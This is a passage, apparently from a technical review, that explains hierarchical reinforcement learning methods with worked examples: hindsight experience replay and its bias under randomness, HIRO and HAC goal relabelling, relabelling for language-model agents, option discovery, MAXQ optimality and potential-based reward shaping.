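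S3 gives the manager a bonus when a goal's outcome is more predictable than the previous goal's, and a penalty when it is less so. These adjustments largely cancel out over an episode. Srivastava and Jerath therefore argue that the bonuses and penalties guide the manager's learning without changing which policy is best.

These are the average success rates after 5 million steps, with standard errors:

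| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the gap | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% ± 0 |
| Pushing the block aside | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| U-shaped corridor | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

Only the gap-crossing result shows a clear advantage, and each method had just five runs. HIRO did far worse on the two block tasks than in its original paper, which reported the best policies found over twice as many steps. In the gap task, S3's goals clustered around the crossing, while HRAC's were scattered. Srivastava and Jerath suggest that predictable goals matter most where a small error, such as pushing a block into the wrong place, can't be undone.

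A preference for predictability adds a criterion that isn't in the task reward, as the termination critic also does. It may discourage the agent from trying a difficult crossing until the worker has practiced enough, but the worker gets less practice if the manager avoids it.

### Goal spaces that leave out the best behaviour

Even a perfect worker can't help if the manager has no way to ask for the right thing. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on how much return an agent can lose in this way. In the simplest case, the manager sets a goal at every step. For each action the agent could take, we look for the goal that makes the worker produce the most similar distribution of next states. Let ε be the largest remaining difference, measured as the greatest gap between the probabilities the two distributions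 give to any event. From any state, the loss in value is then at most

2γ / (1 − γ)² × R_max × ε

where R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state.

Suppose goals in the six-state example specify only how far right a state is, so E and F count as the same goal. Reaching F gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A worker at D that receives the goal "far right" always goes to E. No goal sends it straight to F, so ε is 1. The agent can still repeat the goal at E and reach F one step late, which lowers the value of D from 1 to 0.9. But if entering E also ended the episode, the value of D would fall from 1 to 0.

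The bound is 180 in both cases, which is uninformative; it is useful only when ε is small. If the manager sets goals every c steps, ε becomes a weighted average over those steps, and the factor in front of it simplifies to 2γR_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ)). With γ = 0.99, c = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to at most about 21, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

Nachum and colleagues turned the bound into a way of learning the goal space. A network predicts a point in the goal space from the current state and the next few actions. Training moves the states that follow those actions closer to that point and randomly chosen states further away. This favors a goal space that keeps whatever the agent's actions can change. However, the guarantee covers the worst case, while training uses an average over recorded experience. Even with a good goal space, the manager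 may not learn to use it.

In the Ant tasks, this method performed almost as well as using the robot's exact position to define goals, even when the agent had to work out its position from a small overhead image. With most of the other learned goal spaces, the agent made almost no progress. When the task was to push a small block through a corridor, the learned goals depended more on the block's position than on the robot's. The training objective doesn't include the task reward, so the reward could affect this result only through the experience the agent had collected.

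These methods give each state one fixed position in the goal space. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a distribution over possible goal spaces, so the agent can represent its uncertainty. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, including in environments with random events.

### How much of the benefit is exploration

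An agent with a manager and a worker may succeed because goals make learning easier, or because pursuing them gives the agent better experience to learn from. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate these explanations using four Ant tasks in which HIRO did well and agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

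The first experiments varied how many steps each of the manager's decisions covered, with separate settings for training and for collecting experience. In training, decisions mainly needed to cover more than one step, and extending them further gave no consistent improvement. During experience collection, keeping the same goal for longer helped in three of the four tasks, though an agent that changed its goal at every step still often made progress.

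They then trained an ordinary agent alongside HIRO. It chose single actions, but 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If goals made learning easier, this agent should have done worse than HIRO, but it did about as well in three tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped maze. To do this well, it had to learn from the rewards of three steps at a time. That change didn't help an agent without HIRO's experience.

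Finally, the researchers tested two ways of exploring without a manager:

- Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach random goals, and switches between them every few steps.
- Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and regularly picks one of them at random.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when the robot had to push a block out of its way. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from better exploration. They also found that using separate networks for separate policies helped all of these methods, with or without a manager.

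This is strong evidence about HIRO, because the ordinary agent learned the same tasks once it had good experience. But supporters of hierarchy can point out that better exploration is one of the main reasons for using options. Explore & Exploit also keeps half of the original system, the policy trained to reach goals. The researchers supplied a convenient goal space, the robot's horizontal position, which an agent with only a camera would have to learn.

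The experiments covered only a few designs, all with fixed intervals. Other designs may do more to help an agent learn from its rewards, as longer-lasting codes seemed to do for Kobayashi and colleagues' agent.

Director's results are harder to use as a defence of hierarchy. Director succeeded where an exploring agent without a hierarchy failed, but that agent explored one action at a time, unlike the two alternatives in the 2019 study. Hafner and colleagues also found that Director solved the Ant maze only when the manager received a novelty bonus, and that giving the bonus to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic. This supports the view that the manager helped in that task mainly by exploring over longer periods.

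Transfer may be a better argument for hierarchy, and the 2019 study didn't test it. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FuN to play Atari games with each action repeated four times, then continued training without the repeats. It learned faster than a new agent in every game they tried, while an agent without a hierarchy benefited from its earlier training only in Ms. Pac-Man. The manager's goals describe changes in the game rather than individual button presses, so they could remain useful after the repeats stopped. But the researchers transferred the worker too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the goals.

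## Relabelling experience with goals that were reached

A worker that earns reward only for reaching its manager's goal learns almost nothing from a long run of failures. HIRO's worker instead earns reward for getting closer to the goal. Hindsight experience replay (HER) keeps the success-or-failure reward but afterwards replaces the original goal with one the agent did reach. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

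### Storing an episode twice

HER trains a goal-conditioned policy as follows:

1. The agent receives a goal g and acts towards it for one episode.
2. It stores every step in a replay buffer, a collection of past experience, along with g and the reward for pursuing g.
3. It picks a state it actually reached and looks up a goal g′ that this state satisfies.
4. It stores the same steps again with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
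5. It trains on random samples from the buffer.

The reward is 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step. Suppose an agent in the six-state example starts at A, has three moves to reach F, and gets only as far as D:

| Step | Reward with goal F | Reward with goal D |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | −1 |
| B→C | −1 | −1 |
| C→D | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every move has the same reward, so the agent can't tell which ones were useful. With D as the goal, the last move is a success. If the episode ends at the goal and γ is 0.9, the three moves have returns of −1.9, −1 and 0.

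The agent doesn't have to copy its detour through B. If it has moved from A to C in another episode, Q-learning gives that move a value of −1 for goal D, which is better than −1.9. HER needs an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent took for another purpose. The goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so a recorded move is still accurate when the goal changes.

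### Results on bits and robot arms

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a task where the agent has to turn a random string of bits into a random target string by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so the agent almost never succeeds by chance. A novelty bonus doesn't solve this, because there are too many strings to visit. DQN alone could solve the task with up to 13 bits, and adding HER raised the limit to 50.

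"Hindsight Experience Replay" then tests its method, HER, on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. The object had to finish within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, solved none of the tasks, and adding a visit-count bonus led to some progress only on sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five runs.

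To make the lifting task easier to learn, the researchers began half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could avoid this by placing some targets on the table. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in only two of five trials because it was sensitive to small errors in the estimated position of the box. After they retrained it with noisy positions, it succeeded in all five.

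The researchers also tried rewarding the arm for reducing the distance between the object and the target. With these rewards, DDPG failed on every task, with or without HER. One possible reason is that penalizing the arm for moving the box the wrong way discourages it from touching the box at all, a behaviour the researchers saw in some runs. Distance rewards worked well for HIRO's walking robot, so this result may not apply to other kinds of task.

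### Which states become goals

There are several ways to choose the new goals:

- **Final** uses the last state of the episode.
- **Future** uses k random states that came after the step in question, from the same episode.
- **Episode** uses k random states from anywhere in the same episode.
- **Random** uses k random states from all of training so far.

In the failed episode above, the final strategy always uses D as the new goal. For the step from A to B, the future strategy can use B, C or D, which gives the agent more varied practice. For the step from C to D, the episode strategy might use B, which the agent has already passed, and the random strategy might use E, which the agent has seen only in another episode. With either of those goals, the step is not part of a successful route.

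All the strategies except random solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly. Only the future strategy did so for sliding, and it worked best with k equal to 4 or 8. Performance fell with larger values because too few of the stored steps still had their original goal, already only one in nine at k = 8.

### Practising a goal without wanting it

Relabelling determines which goals the agent practises but doesn't change the goal it is meant to achieve. In the arm experiments, the researchers' program placed the targets, and the agent always acted towards them. Similarly, an agent that has practised reaching D will still head for F if given F as its goal. In novelty-driven methods such as Go-Explore, by contrast, the choice of goal determines where the agent goes next.

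Relabelling can help even if the designer cares about only one goal. When Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the target in the same place in every episode, HER still did much better than DDPG alone, although the agent learned faster when the target varied between episodes.

The new goals come from states the agent has already reached, so they are easy at first and become harder as the agent improves. Klissarov and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum and contrast it with methods that choose which goals to attempt, for instance by favouring goals on which the agent's performance has recently changed. If an agent's success rate stays at 90% for goal C but rises from 20% to 50% for goal D, such a method makes the agent attempt D more often. HER has no such rule, and it can't relabel an episode with goal F until the agent has reached F, although the network may generalise to F from nearby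 goals.

The designer also limits the choice of goals by defining the goal space and the test of success. In the arm tasks, a goal was a position of the object, and the researchers supplied the function that read this position from the state. If the arm moves without touching the box, the relabelled goal is the position where the box already was. Every action then earns a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing about how to move the box. If the goals were gripper positions instead, the same episode would provide useful practice at moving the gripper.

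### Relabelling the manager's goals in HIRO

HIRO relabels the manager's old records because they become misleading as the worker changes. Each record contains the goal the manager set, the task reward over the next ten steps, and where the agent ended up.

In this off-policy correction, Nachum and colleagues score each candidate goal by how well it explains the worker's actions:

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

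where aᵢ is the action the worker took at step i, and π(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state with the candidate goal. (The goal has a subscript because HIRO adjusts it as the agent moves.) The candidate with the highest score replaces the original. There are ten candidates: the original goal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random goals centred on that change.

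For example, suppose the manager once set a goal of moving a robot 10 metres, but the worker moved it only 0.2 metres in each of ten steps. The current worker would move it 1 metre per step for a 10-metre goal and 0.2 metres per step for a 2-metre goal. The original goal scores −½ × 10 × 0.8² = −3.2, while the 2-metre goal scores 0. HIRO therefore changes the recorded goal to 2 metres but leaves the task reward and final position unchanged. The manager can now learn the value of a 2-metre goal from this record.

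Nachum and colleagues also tried relabelling the worker's experience with randomly sampled goals. The agent learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. They suspect this was because the worker had to learn to reach almost any goal, not just those its manager would set. Their method resembled the random strategy, which performed worst in the arm experiments, so goals from later in the same episode might have worked better.

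### Assuming a perfect worker

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) trains the manager as if the worker could already reach its subgoals. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) give the worker at most H moves to reach each subgoal. The manager receives a reward of 0 if the agent reaches the final goal and −1 otherwise.

Suppose H is 2 in the six-state example, the final goal is F, and the manager at A sets F as the subgoal. The worker gets as far as D. HAC can produce three kinds of record from this attempt:

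| Record | Subgoal | Final goal | Manager's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | D | F | −1 |
| Hindsight goal | D | D | 0 |
| Subgoal test | F | F | −2 |

The hindsight action record replaces the subgoal with D, the state the worker reached, as if the manager had chosen D and a perfect worker had gone there. The manager can therefore learn where D leads while the worker is still unreliable. The hindsight goal record also changes the final goal, which applies HER to the manager. HAC applies HER to the worker too.

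These two kinds of record cover only subgoals that the worker can reach within H moves, so the manager's network has no data about more distant subgoals and might give them high values. To prevent this, HAC sometimes tests a subgoal by having the worker follow its policy without exploratory noise. If the worker fails to reach the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −H.

At A, asking for F is now worth −2. Asking for D is worth −1, because the manager can then ask for F and reach it. So the manager learns to choose D, which happens to be at the doorway. With H = 3, the manager could ask for F directly and wouldn't need a subgoal. The subgoals lead toward the final goal, and the designer's choice of H affects how far apart they are.

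Levy and colleagues tested agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. Three levels worked better than two, and two better than one, in every task. The single-level agents also used HER, so relabelling alone doesn't explain the advantage of the hierarchy. Agents did worse without subgoal tests, and when the manager was penalised for misses that the worker's exploratory noise might have caused.

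HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on three robot tasks. However, HIRO doesn't use HER at either level, so this comparison can't show which way of relabelling the manager's subgoals is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two kinds of relabelling in the U-shaped Ant maze. Both sped up learning, but HIRO's worked better.

### When the agent gets lucky

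HER can overestimate how reliably an action reaches a goal when outcomes are random. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) demonstrates this with an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling makes the action look like a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in.

Suppose we add this action to the six-state example, and an agent at A uses it 36 times. Each combination of the six possible goals and six landing places occurs once. The agent stores each jump once with its original goal and four times with the state where it landed. For goal F, it has:

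- 6 records with the original goal, of which 1 is a success
- 24 relabelled records, all of them successes

The agent therefore estimates that jumping reaches F 25 times out of 30, or 83% of the time. The true figure is one in six, or 17%. If reaching F earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, walking there in three moves is worth 0.81, less than the estimated 0.83 for jumping, so the agent would choose to jump.

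Blier and Ollivier prove that HER always overvalues this action, and their agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that HER has no such bias if every action has a deterministic outcome and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state, which helps explain why HER works well in many simulated robot tasks. They propose methods that are also unbiased in random environments, but give noisier updates and learn less efficiently than HER when outcomes are deterministic.

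Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, correct the bias by giving each record a weight. In simplified form, the weight is

p / (αp + (1 − α)p′)

Here p is the probability that the agent will reach the goal later in the episode, judged before it sees the result of its action. The same probability once the next state is known is p′, and α is the share of goals drawn at random instead of from states later in the episode.

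In the jumping example, suppose the agent stores only one relabelled copy of each jump, so that α is 1/2. It then has 12 records for goal F, of which 7 are successes. p is 1/6 for every record. If the agent landed at F, p′ is 1 and the weight is 2/7. If it landed elsewhere, p′ is 0 and the weight is 2. The seven successes now count as 2 and the five failures as 10, so the estimate is 2/12, which is correct.

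In practice, a neural network has to estimate these probabilities. Schramm and colleagues also limit the size of the weights to keep training stable, which reintroduces a little bias. In one test, a robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. It succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. In another, a simulated car trained with HER learned to run red lights, while one trained with USHER waited. The two methods did about equally well on robot-arm tasks without randomness. On a physical robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

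An earlier paper, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), attributes the problem to the policy. HER relabels an action with a new goal even if the policy would have been unlikely to take that action for that goal. *ARCHER* compensates by making rewards for relabelled experience higher than those for real experience, and reports faster learning in two simulated arm environments. This doesn't correct for luck, though. In the jumping example, raising the reward for relabelled successes would make the jump look even better.

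### Relabelling recorded data

An agent can also relabel recordings made by people or other agents, without taking any actions of its own. Any state in a recording can serve as a goal for the steps before it. In the six-state example, a recording of someone walking A→C→D→E gives six pairs of a start state and a later goal, even if the person only wanted to reach E.

A hierarchical agent can also use a state partway along the recorded route as a subgoal. With a gap of two moves, the manager learns from the recording that D is a suitable subgoal when the agent is at A and heading for E, and the worker learns that moving to C is a suitable first step towards D. With a gap of one move, C would be the subgoal instead. The designer's choice of gap and the routes in the recordings therefore determine which subgoals the agent learns to set. Without further experience, the agent can't find out whether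 it would reach a subgoal as reliably as the person did.

Goals can be written instructions as well as states. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several systems, including DIAL and SPRINT, that relabel robot recordings with written instructions so that a policy can learn to follow a wider range of them. Another system, SOAR, uses a vision-language model to propose tasks for a robot and judge whether it succeeded. The robot then learns by imitating its recorded actions.

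The 2026 paper relabels failures while the robot is still learning. Its method starts with a task the robot can't yet do, finds tasks that the robot's failed attempts accomplished, and trains the robot on those as well. For example, a robot told to put a cup in a drawer but that left it on the counter could learn from the attempt how to put a cup on the counter. The aim is for skills such as grasping the cup to carry over to the original task.

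When an instruction describes a route, changing only the destination may not be enough. If an agent was told to pass the sofa and stop at the window, but it went through the kitchen and stopped at the fridge, the new instruction "stop at the fridge" leaves out most of its route. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to write a new instruction for the whole path, and checks that the instruction matches the path.

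### Relabelling the failures of language-model agents

A language model's arithmetic mistakes are simple to relabel because a program can check the answer. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) takes failed attempts, computes the number that the model's steps produce, and puts that number into the prompt as the new target. Suppose the task is to make 23 from 3, 4 and 5, and the model writes 3 × 4 + 5. The result is 17, so the attempt becomes a correct solution for making 17. The model then trains on both the relabelled attempts and the original successes. Relabelling is most useful early in training, when nearly every attempt would otherwise receive a reward of 0.

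It is harder to relabel an agent that searches the web or uses software, because its result may not be a single number. *AgentHER* (2026) starts with a collection of failed runs, each containing the agent's written reasoning, its actions and what it observed. It then writes a new goal for each run and keeps the result only if it meets two conditions:

- The agent's observations support every factual claim the new goal implies.
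- Two language models, acting as independent judges, are each sufficiently confident that the run achieves the new goal.

Suppose an agent had to find a hotel for under $100 but found one for $120. "Find a hotel for under $150" could be a valid new goal, but "find the cheapest hotel in the city" would be valid only if the agent had checked the other hotels. With 100 successful runs and 300 failed ones, relabelling could produce up to 400 training examples, or fewer if it rejects some.

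*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled runs to build a knowledge base that the agent can consult. A component called the Reflector reads each run and records lessons from it. The lessons are about what went wrong if the run counts as a failure, but about what to do if the same behaviour counts as a success at a new task.

Relabelling raised the share of successful runs available to the Reflector from 50% to about 66%, roughly what we would expect if each failure yielded one extra success. It also improved the agent's success rate on every benchmark with every search strategy tested. BREW has the agent attempt the relabelled task again, and the second attempt may differ from the first, which gives the Reflector new material. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the new labels.

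The second attempt may also help expose lucky successes. If an agent found the right page only because a search engine happened to rank it first that day, AgentHER's judges could correctly decide that the run met its new goal, but that wouldn't show whether the same actions would work again.

Written goals also allow a wider choice of labels than positions on a table do. The hotel run could be relabelled as an example of finding a room for under $150, comparing prices, or using a booking site, and each label would teach the agent something different. The robot-arm experiments used the researchers' function to determine which goal a state satisfied, whereas AgentHER uses a language model, within the designers' rules for a valid goal.

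## Testing how far the task reward constrains the subgoals

The task reward affects the choice of subgoals in some discovery methods but not in others. In this table, "not at all" means the rule for choosing subgoals doesn't use the task reward, although the reward may still affect the experience the agent collects.

| Method family | End it typically selects | How the task reward enters |
|---|---|---|
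| Graph cuts, relative novelty, betweenness | Doorways and other bottlenecks | Not at all, unless the designer weights journeys by reward |
| Diverse density, subgoal automata | States or events that successes share | By labelling successes |
| Skill chaining | Places where the next option can start | By labelling the goal |
| Eigenoptions, covering options | Distant ends of the state graph | Not at all |
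| Default-representation options | Distant places, by routes that avoid penalties | By weighting paths |
| Novelty methods | Rarely visited states | Not at all |
| DIAYN, METRA and similar methods | States that are easy to tell apart or far away | Not at all |
| Options inferred from demonstrations | Whatever the demonstrators were pursuing | Not at all |
| Option-critic | Places where another option looks better | By gradient |
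| MODAC | States that help with the training tasks | By gradient, through the option reward |
| Reward-respecting subtasks | A chosen feature, by a route that earns well | By weighting routes and stopping places |
| Manager-worker systems | States the manager has found worthwhile | Through the manager |
| Hindsight relabelling | States the agent has already reached | Not at all, except through a manager |

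Methods that label successes use very little of the information in the reward. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) have the agent record traces, lists of high-level events such as picking up a key in a game. A logic-based learner then looks for the smallest automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows, that separates the traces that completed the task from those that didn't. The condition on each arrow is a subgoal. The agent builds a new automaton only when the current one misclassifies a trace. With these automata, agents eventually earned about as much reward as with handwritten ones.

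Multiplying the reward for success by 100 would not change any label, so the subgoals could all stay the same, but changing what counts as a success could replace every subgoal. The designer also limits the possible subgoals by supplying the list of events.

Eigenoptions ignore the task reward, even in Lintunen and Machado's recent agent. Machado and colleagues point out that the reward would not be hard to add, and later work on the default representation adds it.

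### Why the best return can't rank sets of options

Suppose each move in the six-state example gives a reward of −1, except the move from D to F, which gives −10. The task ends at F, and there is no discounting. From C, the best route is C→D→E→F, with a return of −3. The route C→D→F has a return of −11.

Now suppose the agent has a set of options O as well as its primitive actions A. If V*(A) is the best return it can achieve with primitive actions alone, then

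V*(A) ≤ V*(A ∪ O) ≤ V*(A)

The first inequality holds because the agent can ignore the options. The second holds because options affect the environment only through the primitive actions they choose. An agent with options may act differently in the same state depending on which option is running, but in a Markov decision process this cannot earn a higher return than the best policy that depends only on the current state. The two best returns are therefore equal.

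An option that follows D→E→F, one that goes straight from D to F, and one that walks once around the left-hand room all leave the best return from C at −3. The best return therefore gives us no reason to prefer any of them, and we need another criterion, such as how quickly the agent learns, how often it must decide, or how many options it may have.

For example, suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 each time it chooses an action or option. Without options, it makes three choices on the best route from C, for a total of −4.5. An option for D→E→F reduces this to two choices and a total of −4. The direct option doesn't help, because using it gives −12. The penalty therefore ranks the options. Similar penalties can help prevent option collapse. But a penalty above 8 would make an agent without options prefer the direct route, because it has one fewer choice.

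Klissarov and colleagues point out that hierarchical agents often give up some return to learn faster. The task reward alone doesn't determine how much return to give up, so the designer has to decide.

### When the hierarchy rules out the best behaviour

The argument no longer applies if the options replace the primitive actions. If an agent at D can only use the direct option, its best return from C falls to −11. The managers in most manager-worker systems face a similar restriction, because they can act only through the worker.

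Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, studies hierarchies of subtasks written by a programmer. He distinguishes two standards that are weaker than full optimality:

- A **hierarchically optimal** policy earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy.
- A **recursively optimal** policy solves each subtask as well as possible, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

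A two-room maze shows the difference. A robot has to leave the left-hand room by an upper or lower door and then reach a goal in the right-hand room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The subtask of leaving the room ends at either door, with no extra reward for choosing one over the other, so its best policy is to take the nearer door. But the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one.

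Suppose the robot is one move from the lower door and three from the upper door. The subtask's optimal policy takes the lower door, for a total reward of −1 − 6 = −7, although the upper door would give −3 − 2 = −5. The recursively optimal policy is therefore not hierarchically optimal. Adding final rewards of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower door fixes this, because the subtask's return then includes the reward for the rest of the task.

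Recursive optimality is still useful because the agent can learn a subtask without knowing where it will be used, so the subtask is easier to reuse. But setting the right final rewards requires knowing how valuable each ending is. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves the subtasks, and revises the guesses until the result is hierarchically optimal. Repeating the calculation can take as long as solving the task without a hierarchy. In his own experiments, Dietterich usually gave desired endings a final reward of 0 and others a large penalty, such as −100.

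The desired endings can also be chosen badly. Suppose the robot can move back to the left, and the subtask for the right-hand room counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as a success. From most places a door is closer than the goal, so the robot keeps leaving and coming back in, completing subtasks without ever finishing the task.

### Keeping the task reward inside the option

An option can also fail because of how it reaches its subgoal. With the costs from the six-state example, consider an option that starts at D and aims for F:

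| Route | Moves | Task reward | Task reward plus a stopping bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D→F | 1 | −10 | −5 |
| D→E→F | 2 | −2 | 3 |

An option trained only to reach F quickly takes the direct route and loses 10. If its option reward is the task reward plus a bonus of 5 for stopping at F, it goes through E instead. Both routes earn the same bonus, so the task reward determines which is better. But the bonus must be large enough for the option to go to F at all. If it is less than 1 and stopping anywhere else earns nothing, the option does better by stopping after a single move with a small penalty.

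This is an example of a reward-respecting subtask. Sutton and colleagues define the final payment for stopping in state s as

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

Here v(s) is the estimated task value of the state, and x(s) measures how strongly some feature is present, such as being in a hallway. The feature's current weight in the value estimate is w, and w̄ is a high value that this weight sometimes takes. The v(s) term addresses the two-door problem because it can lead the option to choose a more valuable exit even when it is farther away. Without the bonus, the option would be trained on something close to the whole task and would probably add little.

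In the two-room grid with the costly field, the agent learned a model of each option and used it for planning. Compared with using primitive actions alone, planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option and slower with the shortest-path option. The shortest-path option may have slowed planning because the agent had to consider five choices in each state instead of four. Another reason is that this option was rarely part of a good route.

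When later rewards are discounted, the size of the bonus can change which route the option takes. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 100 at F in the six-state example, the direct route returns −10 + 100 = 90 and the route through E returns −1 − 0.9 + 90 = 88.1. The option therefore takes the direct route, despite its reward of −10, and would do so for any bonus above 81.

Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in their grid. With a bonus weight w̄ of 1, the option avoided the costly field, while with a weight of 100 it took the shortest path. A weight of 10 gave intermediate behaviour but still sped up planning. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

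They then compared four kinds of options in a four-rooms grid with random slips. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with primitive actions alone was slower at first but ended slightly ahead of planning with any of the options. This final difference may not mean much, because they measured the planner's own value estimates, some of which were higher than any achievable return.

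Option-critic did poorly even though its options were trained directly on the task reward. The agent learned to reach the goal, but its options were accurate only in the states it usually visited. The planner chose states from the whole grid, and in many of them the options behaved almost at random. Training on the task reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an option will be useful elsewhere.

These experiments show that the task reward can strongly influence an option's route even when people choose its destination. The researchers themselves chose the hallways as features, and they leave open how an agent should decide which features to pursue.

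### Options that avoid penalised regions

The default representation lets the task reward influence the choice of subgoals as well as the routes. Like the successor representation, it describes how states connect, but it gives less weight to paths with low rewards. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) write each entry as

Z(s, s′) = Σ P(τ) exp(r(τ)/λ)

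The sum is over all paths τ from s to s′. P(τ) is the probability that a default policy, usually a random walk, takes path τ, and r(τ) is the total reward along that path. A smaller λ makes differences in reward matter more.

In the six-state example, a random walk from D takes the direct path to F with probability 1/3 and the path through E with probability 1/6. With the costs of the moves as rewards and λ = 1.3, the direct path contributes exp(−10/1.3)/3, or about 0.00015, and the path through E contributes exp(−2/1.3)/6, or about 0.036. The path through E therefore contributes about 235 times as much, although a random walk is only half as likely to take it.

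If every state has the same negative reward, the formula in matrix form is Z = (kI − P)⁻¹, where k is a constant. Z and the successor representation then have the same eigenvectors as P, so changing every reward from −1 to −2 doesn't change the eigenvectors. They do change when some states have lower rewards than others.

Tse and colleagues' method, reward-aware covering eigenoptions (RACE), uses the main eigenvector of the default representation to discover options as the agent explores. They compared it with the same procedure using the successor representation, in four grids where ordinary steps gave a reward of −1 and steps on certain tiles gave −20.

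RACE was better at avoiding the tiles with extra penalties, but it often took detours that used up steps, so its agent visited slightly fewer states. Without the extra penalties, both methods explored about equally well. In some tests, a random walk earned more reward than RACE, but only because it didn't get far enough to reach the penalized tiles. A high reward during exploration can therefore mean that the agent explored too little.

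The researchers also trained a separate Q-learning policy on the experience each agent had collected, and it learned faster from RACE's data. The reward-blind options could lead to the goal by a low-reward route, so a policy trained on their data learned that route first.

These experiments stored separate values for every state. Tse and Machado (2026), in *DROGO*, instead train a neural network to output the logarithm of the main eigenvector. Their analysis also shows why the eigenvector avoids penalised states. The eigenvector u keeps two terms small:

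½ Σ P(s, s′) (u(s) − u(s′))² + Σ exp(−r(s)/λ) u(s)²

The first term makes neighbouring states have similar values, as in an ordinary Laplacian eigenvector. The second pushes values towards 0, especially in states with large penalties. With λ = 1.3, the coefficient of u(s)² is about 2.2 when the reward is −1 and 4.8 million when it is −20. Heavily penalised states therefore end up with very small values, and an option that climbs the eigenvector tends to go around them.

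The network learned the eigenvector accurately in four grids, including from pixel images. However, Tse and Machado started their data collection from random places throughout each grid, and tested the eigenvector as extra guidance for Q-learning rather than as a way to discover options. In the four-rooms grid, the agent that learned from pixels visited penalised states an average of 7 times during training, compared with 130 times with the successor representation. In a larger grid of rooms, the averages were 54 and 173. There was little difference in the other two grids.

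*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) gives the reward an even more direct role. It measures how easily a random walk can get from each state to each end state, again giving less weight to paths with lower total reward. Each end state then provides an option reward, without the need to compute eigenvectors.

In a four-rooms grid with four goals of different values, using all the end states gave a higher average reward than either earlier representation. The options led the agent more directly to the better goals. But the designer has to mark the end states in advance, which limits the possible subgoals before the reward influences which ones the agent reaches.

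### Potential-based shaping

A designer may want to guide an agent with extra rewards without changing what counts as the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is 0 wherever the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total doesn't depend on the route, so every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

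Suppose E has a potential of 3 in the six-state example, every other state has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The agent gains 3 when it enters E and loses 3 when it leaves, so the route D→E→F still has a total reward of −2. But if the designer instead gives a reward of 3 for each visit to E, the agent can go back and forth between D and E without ever finishing the task, because it gains 3 and loses only 2 on each round trip. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that aren't based on a potential.

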